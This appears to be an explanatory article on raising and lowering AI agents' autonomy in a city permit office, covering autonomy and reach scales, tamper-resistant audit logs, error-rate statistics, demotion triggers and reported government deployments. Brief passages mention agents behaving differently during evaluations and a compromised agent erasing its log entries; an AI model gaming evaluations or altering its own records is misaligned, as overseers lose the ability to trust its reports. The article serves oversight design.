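At level 3, the agent might ask the clerk how the office treats postponed projects. At level 4, it would show her a finished refund and ask for a yes or no.

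The levels describe a design choice, so a very capable model can work at level 2. A better model moves up only when somebody decides to give it more freedom.

Safin and Balta adapt the same five levels but let the human intervene at level 5, where the original allows only an emergency off-switch. A city buying a "level 5" agent should ask which version the vendor means, because with only an off-switch, a clerk who notices one wrong payment has to stop every case to block it.

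### Two scales for six steps

Safin and Balta's second scale measures how far an action reaches, from drafting text at level 1 to payments and final records at level 5. A clerk's approval doesn't change an action's place on this scale, because an approved payment is just as hard to reverse as an unapproved one. The permit office might place its agent's steps like this:

| Step | Clerk's role | Autonomy | Reach |
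|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Observer | 5 | 3 |
| Identify the payer | Observer | 5 | 3 |
| Apply the fee rule | Consultant, when the rule is unclear | 3 | 1 |
| Amend the permit record | Observer of a pending entry | 5 | 4 |
| Pay | Approver | 4 | 5 |
| Send the decision | Approver | 4 | 5 |

The manager should decide whether to raise or lower autonomy for one step at a time, and within that step for one kind of claim, rather than rate the agent as a whole. Taking the highest level on each scale would give the agent a 5 on both, which describes an agent that pays with nobody involved, and no step in the table works that way. An average would hide the payment step among four low-risk ones.

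In Safin and Balta's example, a public body used an agent to forward incoming documents by email. At first, an expert approved each item before the agent sent it. As accuracy improved, the public body dropped that approval, except for items where the classifier's confidence was low. The change affected a single step, and the agent's reach stayed the same. Safin and Balta give no error rates from before or after the change, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it worked.

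### A ladder with three steps

In a September 2026 FedScoop opinion piece, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes a simpler scheme. Advisory systems read information and propose actions for a person to take. Bounded agents take reversible actions with short-lived credentials and full logs. Consequential agents can alter important records, write to outsiders without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Tsipursky wants agencies to require independent evaluation, strong isolation and tested incident procedures before granting consequential authority.

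This ladder combines autonomy and reach, which makes it easy to use in a purchasing decision. It is too coarse for managing the permit agent, because sending one routine letter without review would put the agent on the same level as agents that run code on sensitive networks.

Tsipursky's other proposal, which is more useful here, is to give every agent an authority statement that lists its credentials, the data and networks it can reach, and what it may do without approval. If the manager had to rewrite that statement for each promotion, she could see that "may prepare refunds" was about to become "may pay refunds of up to €200". The article offers no data on whether such statements prevent incidents.

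### What the log must record

The manager also needs an audit log from which she can count comparable cases and recognise errors. An entry for claim 4,117 could contain:

| Field | Example | Use in deciding on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, model and instructions | Refund agent 3.2, with the exact model version | Separates one version's record from the next |
| Principal | The clerk who assigned the claim | Shows on whose authority the agent acted |
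| Kind of claim | Fee paid twice | Lets the office compare like with like |
| Evidence read | Application and receipt, with a digest of each | Shows what the model had in front of it |
| Proposed action | Pay €80 to the architect | Reveals errors that a check later stopped |
| Executed action | Pay €80 to the client | Shows what took effect |
| Approval | Clerk's name, time and length of review | Measures the reviewer as well |
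| Outcome | The bank's confirmation | Confirms that the payment happened |
| Later correction | None so far | Can turn an apparently clean case into an error |

The office needs a record of both the action the agent proposed and the action that was executed. In the earlier example, software checks cut the error rate from 6% of proposals to about 2.5% of the actions that got through, but the lower rate applies only while the checks are on.

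Corrections arrive late, so an agent's most recent weeks always look better than they were. If applicants usually take six weeks to complain, the office shouldn't count a case as error-free until six weeks have passed.

### Keeping the agent out of the log

The office's program and the payment system should write these entries, and the agent should have no permission to add, change or delete them. Otherwise the agent could mistakenly record a payment that never happened, and an attacker who controlled it could erase the evidence. The office would also be relying on the agent's own account of its work when deciding whether to give it more autonomy.

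Staff shouldn't edit old entries either. They can make a correction by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, and each entry can include a digest of the one before it so that deletions can be detected. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

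The guidance describes what happens when records are poor. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each contribute to a decision to approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Staff can't establish which component or design choice caused the error because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque.

Suppose three agents handle a refund and it wrongly goes to the architect, who is listed as the applicant. If every hand-off carries the claim number and the log keeps each request and reply, a clerk can look for the first entry that contains the architect's account. She may find that the retrieval agent returned exactly what the planning agent had asked for, "the applicant's account". The planning agent's instructions then need correcting. Without those entries, the office would have to restrict all three agents or guess which one was at fault. Even a complete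 log won't show why the model chose the word "applicant".

### What 300 clean cases prove

If an agent's true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 cases:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%**

When an agent's record has no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases. An office with 300 clean cases can therefore still expect up to about 100 errors in the next 10,000. To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 clean cases (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999).

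*Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) reports this uncertainty openly for an assistant that answers citizens' questions. Auditors found no invented numbers in 40 answers, and the paper notes that the true rate could still be as high as 8.81%. (It uses a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher bound.)

The permit agent gets 6% of all cases wrong, so it would almost never get 300 in a row right. It might do so with a simpler kind of claim, such as refunds of fees that someone paid twice. Suppose these make up half of the year's claims, or about 100 a week. The office could then collect 300 cases in three weeks, but 3,000 would take 30 weeks.

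The calculation assumes the office finds every error. If reviewers catch only half, 300 cases without a detected error are consistent with a true error rate as high as about 2%. The calculation also assumes the office fixes the number of cases in advance. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean batch of 300. If the office keeps testing and promotes the agent after its first clean batch, the agent has about a 40% chance of promotion within ten batches.

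The office must also measure accuracy in the right unit. According to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported 94% accuracy per issue but 83% per claim. Three independent issues per claim would account for the difference, since 0.94³ ≈ 0.83.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) raises a similar problem. On average, 76% of a language model's checks needed no human intervention, including some that were obviously wrong. With about 7,000 fields across 200 applications, an evaluator would still need to intervene in roughly eight checks per application.

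### How low the rate has to be

How low an agent's error rate must be before the office can drop a review depends on the action. A €3 review that catches half of the errors pays for itself, by the earlier formula, only if the error rate is above a certain level. The office can drop the review if it can show that the agent's rate is below that level.

| Loss from one error | Share recovered | Review pays above | Clean cases needed to show a lower rate |
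|---|---|---|---|
| €80, a mean refund | 75% | 30% | 9 |
| €500, the largest refund allowed | 75% | 4.8% | 61 |
| €2,000, an invented value for disclosing an address | Nothing | 0.3% | 998 |

If money were all that mattered, nine clean cases would be enough to let the agent pay €80 refunds without review. Letting it send the accompanying letter without review requires far more evidence, because the letter can expose somebody's address. This is another reason to raise autonomy separately for each step, so that the agent could be allowed to pay refunds long before it is allowed to write to people.

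### When the record stops applying

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. If the office switches to a new model, the 300 clean cases remain a true record, but only of the old one. Shajari proposes narrowing an agent's authority when its evidence stops applying and widening it again when new evidence supports that. He has tested the idea only in simulated trading.

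*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes a similar position. It proposes certificates in which an outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quicker after a minor change. For example, a tool that edits the payee register would let the permit agent make mistakes that were impossible before.

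Frequent model updates can make strong evidence impossible to collect. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, an office that needs 30 weeks to collect 3,000 cases will never finish. It can shorten the wait by running the new model on saved claims, with payments and letters switched off, and comparing the results with the corrected outcomes. This quickly shows whether the model has become worse at old claims, but it doesn't test how the model handles a live system or a new kind of applicant.

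An agent's record can also become a less reliable guide when the mix of claims changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose it gets 1% of form-based claims wrong and 15% of claims that depend on a letter. If letters make up 5% of the work, the overall error rate is 1.7%. If the city simplifies its form and 30% of applicants now explain themselves in a letter, the rate rises to 5.2%.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, which is another reason trial results may be too favourable. Ordinary cases checked afterwards, with nothing to signal the check to the agent, are better evidence than a test that is labelled as one.

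### Errors too rare to show up

Suppose one case in 10,000 triggers an error that costs €200,000. That error costs an average of €20 per case, compared with €1.20 for all the ordinary errors of an unreviewed agent. Yet the office has a 74% chance of processing 3,000 cases in a row without encountering the €200,000 error.

Errors with a common cause are even harder to rule out. If a new fee rule comes into force once a year, the office gets only one test a year of whether the agent misreads new rules, no matter how many claims the agent settles. After three years without such a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of one is still 63% a year.

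A good record shouldn't exempt an agent from payment caps, the payee register or the holding period, because these limit the cost of errors the office hasn't yet seen. The office can also write test cases for rare situations, such as a rule change during a claim, instead of waiting for them to occur.

### From working alongside staff to sampled review

The permit office could widen the agent's autonomy in three stages, separately for each kind of claim.

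1. **Alongside staff.** The agent proposes a result but can't change anything. A clerk decides the claim without seeing the proposal, and a second clerk settles any disagreement, because the first may be wrong.
2. **Approval of each action.** The agent prepares the refund and a clerk accepts or refuses it. The office plants known errors to measure how many she catches.
3. **Sampled review.** The agent pays and sends standard letters within its limits. A clerk checks a random 20 cases a week afterwards.

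Before each move, the manager examines the log and signs a new authority statement. For the 5,000 claims about double payments, moving from the second stage to the third would cut the yearly review cost from €15,000 to €3,000.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a formal rule for promoting an agent to greater autonomy. The share of outputs that people correct must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three measurement periods earlier. A quality score must also pass, if the organisation has a reliable one, and a person must authorise the change. Taken literally, this rule would never promote an agent that had needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate couldn't fall. A ceiling on the correction rate and a minimum number of cases would be enough.

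Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped looking, and they recommend regular checks with planted cases. Both work for Pheo, the company behind the design. Their small trial used a language model to score the quality of text and didn't test whether the promotion rule raises autonomy at the right time.

The Five Eyes guidance likewise recommends phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's autonomy or roll it back, but it sets no error rates or sample sizes. It also describes increasing access and autonomy together, but the permit office would do better to change one at a time. If the office gave the agent a new tool and removed the approvals in the same week, nobody could tell which change had caused a rise in errors. The guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, so an office that follows it strictly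 might stop at the second stage for payments.

### Triggers for demotion

A person should have to approve any increase in an agent's autonomy, but a reduction shouldn't have to wait for approval. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires no authorisation for reducing autonomy. This difference is justified because a needless reduction wastes some hours of review, while a late one can let the agent send money and letters to the wrong people.

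| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Three errors among the last 80 sampled cases | Approvals return for that kind of claim |
| One letter or payment to the wrong person | The agent stops sending or paying on such claims until staff find the cause |
| A new model, tool or set of instructions | The agent goes back to working alongside staff |
| A new fee rule, or a sharp change in the mix of claims | Approvals return for the affected claims |
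| Reviewers approve within seconds or miss planted errors | Another reviewer takes over, and promotions stop |
| Missing log entries | The agent may only read |

Several designs include parts of this list. *Soei* (2026) would automatically demote a coding agent if a model upgrade worsened one of its tracked measures. For agents that repair computer networks, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) lowers autonomy only for the category of incident in which failures have passed a threshold. *Making Agents More Consistent* suspends unattended work when a reviewer approves in seconds, never opens the evidence and hasn't refused anything for a quarter.

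The first trigger depends on chance as well as the agent's performance. With 20 cases a week, the office checks 80 in four weeks. If the error rate jumps to 10%, there is a 99% chance that those 80 cases contain at least three errors. At an acceptable rate of 1%, the chance is about 5%, but over a year of four-week periods, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly even. The office could require four errors to get fewer false alarms, but it would then detect smaller increases in the error rate more slowly.

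A demotion should also stop work the agent has already queued. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. A payment system could then reject a refund approved under version 41 once version 42 is in force, and require a new decision.

Lowering an agent's autonomy returns work to staff. If the agent may no longer settle double payments on its own, clerks must suddenly review all 100 of these claims a week instead of 20, which takes six more hours. An office that has already cut those hours will be tempted to raise the threshold or ignore the alarm. It could keep some staff time in reserve, or announce in advance that refunds will take longer after a demotion.

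### What public bodies have reported

Public bodies have started to give AI systems more authority, but the published results mostly concern use and speed. The UK's GOV.UK Chat has little authority because it only answers questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The service measured accuracy, safety, speed and trust.

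South Korea's AI Government24 recommends services, and the citizen decides whether to apply. Between March and June 2026 it handled 30 million conversations, and 54.9% of users chose a recommended service and went on to the application process. Cognizant, a vendor, relays these government figures in *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026). They show that people followed the recommendations, but not whether the recommendations were right.

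Diia.AI in Ukraine goes further and issues official documents. Users can request income and residency certificates in a chat, but for a traffic fine the agent only provides a link for the citizen to pay. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it and received over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. In May 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* still described the agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, as an open beta. The announcement gives no error rate.

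At Australia's Fair Work Commission, an internal agent helps set up staff access to systems from overseas. This takes five minutes instead of 30, according to iTnews' *How the Fair Work Commission safely deployed Agentic AI in weeks*, a promotional feature about the vendor Workato. The agent has considerable authority, because a mistake could let the wrong person into the commission's systems. The time saved doesn't measure how often that happens.

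Larger savings are harder to attribute to agents. FedTech reports that an automated decision support system helped the Department of Veterans Affairs cut average claims processing from 141 days to 81, but doesn't describe the system as a language-model agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that Virginia cut permit processing times by nearly 80% after using agentic AI to scan regulatory documents. If the savings came from simplifying the rules, they are weak evidence for letting an agent handle permits. The same article reports that fewer than a third of US federal agencies have a documented procedure for shutting an agent off, although more than half plan pilots.

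Some officials already want to remove approvals. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that Ankur Saini of the US Department of Transportation sees no alternative for work on the scale of its 500,000 yearly inspections of motor carriers. The department is considering agents for low-risk steps, such as asking a carrier for documents. The plan has no results yet, but it starts with an action that does little harm if the agent gets it wrong.

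In November 2026, Amy Gleason, administrator of the US DOGE Service, suggested better measures. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that she wants agencies to examine whether a service completes real tasks, handles exceptions and involves a human when it should. She also said that staff at the federal health department don't yet have agents at work. Ukraine has enough cases to measure one such task precisely. If auditors checked all 6,000 certificates and found none wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.05%.
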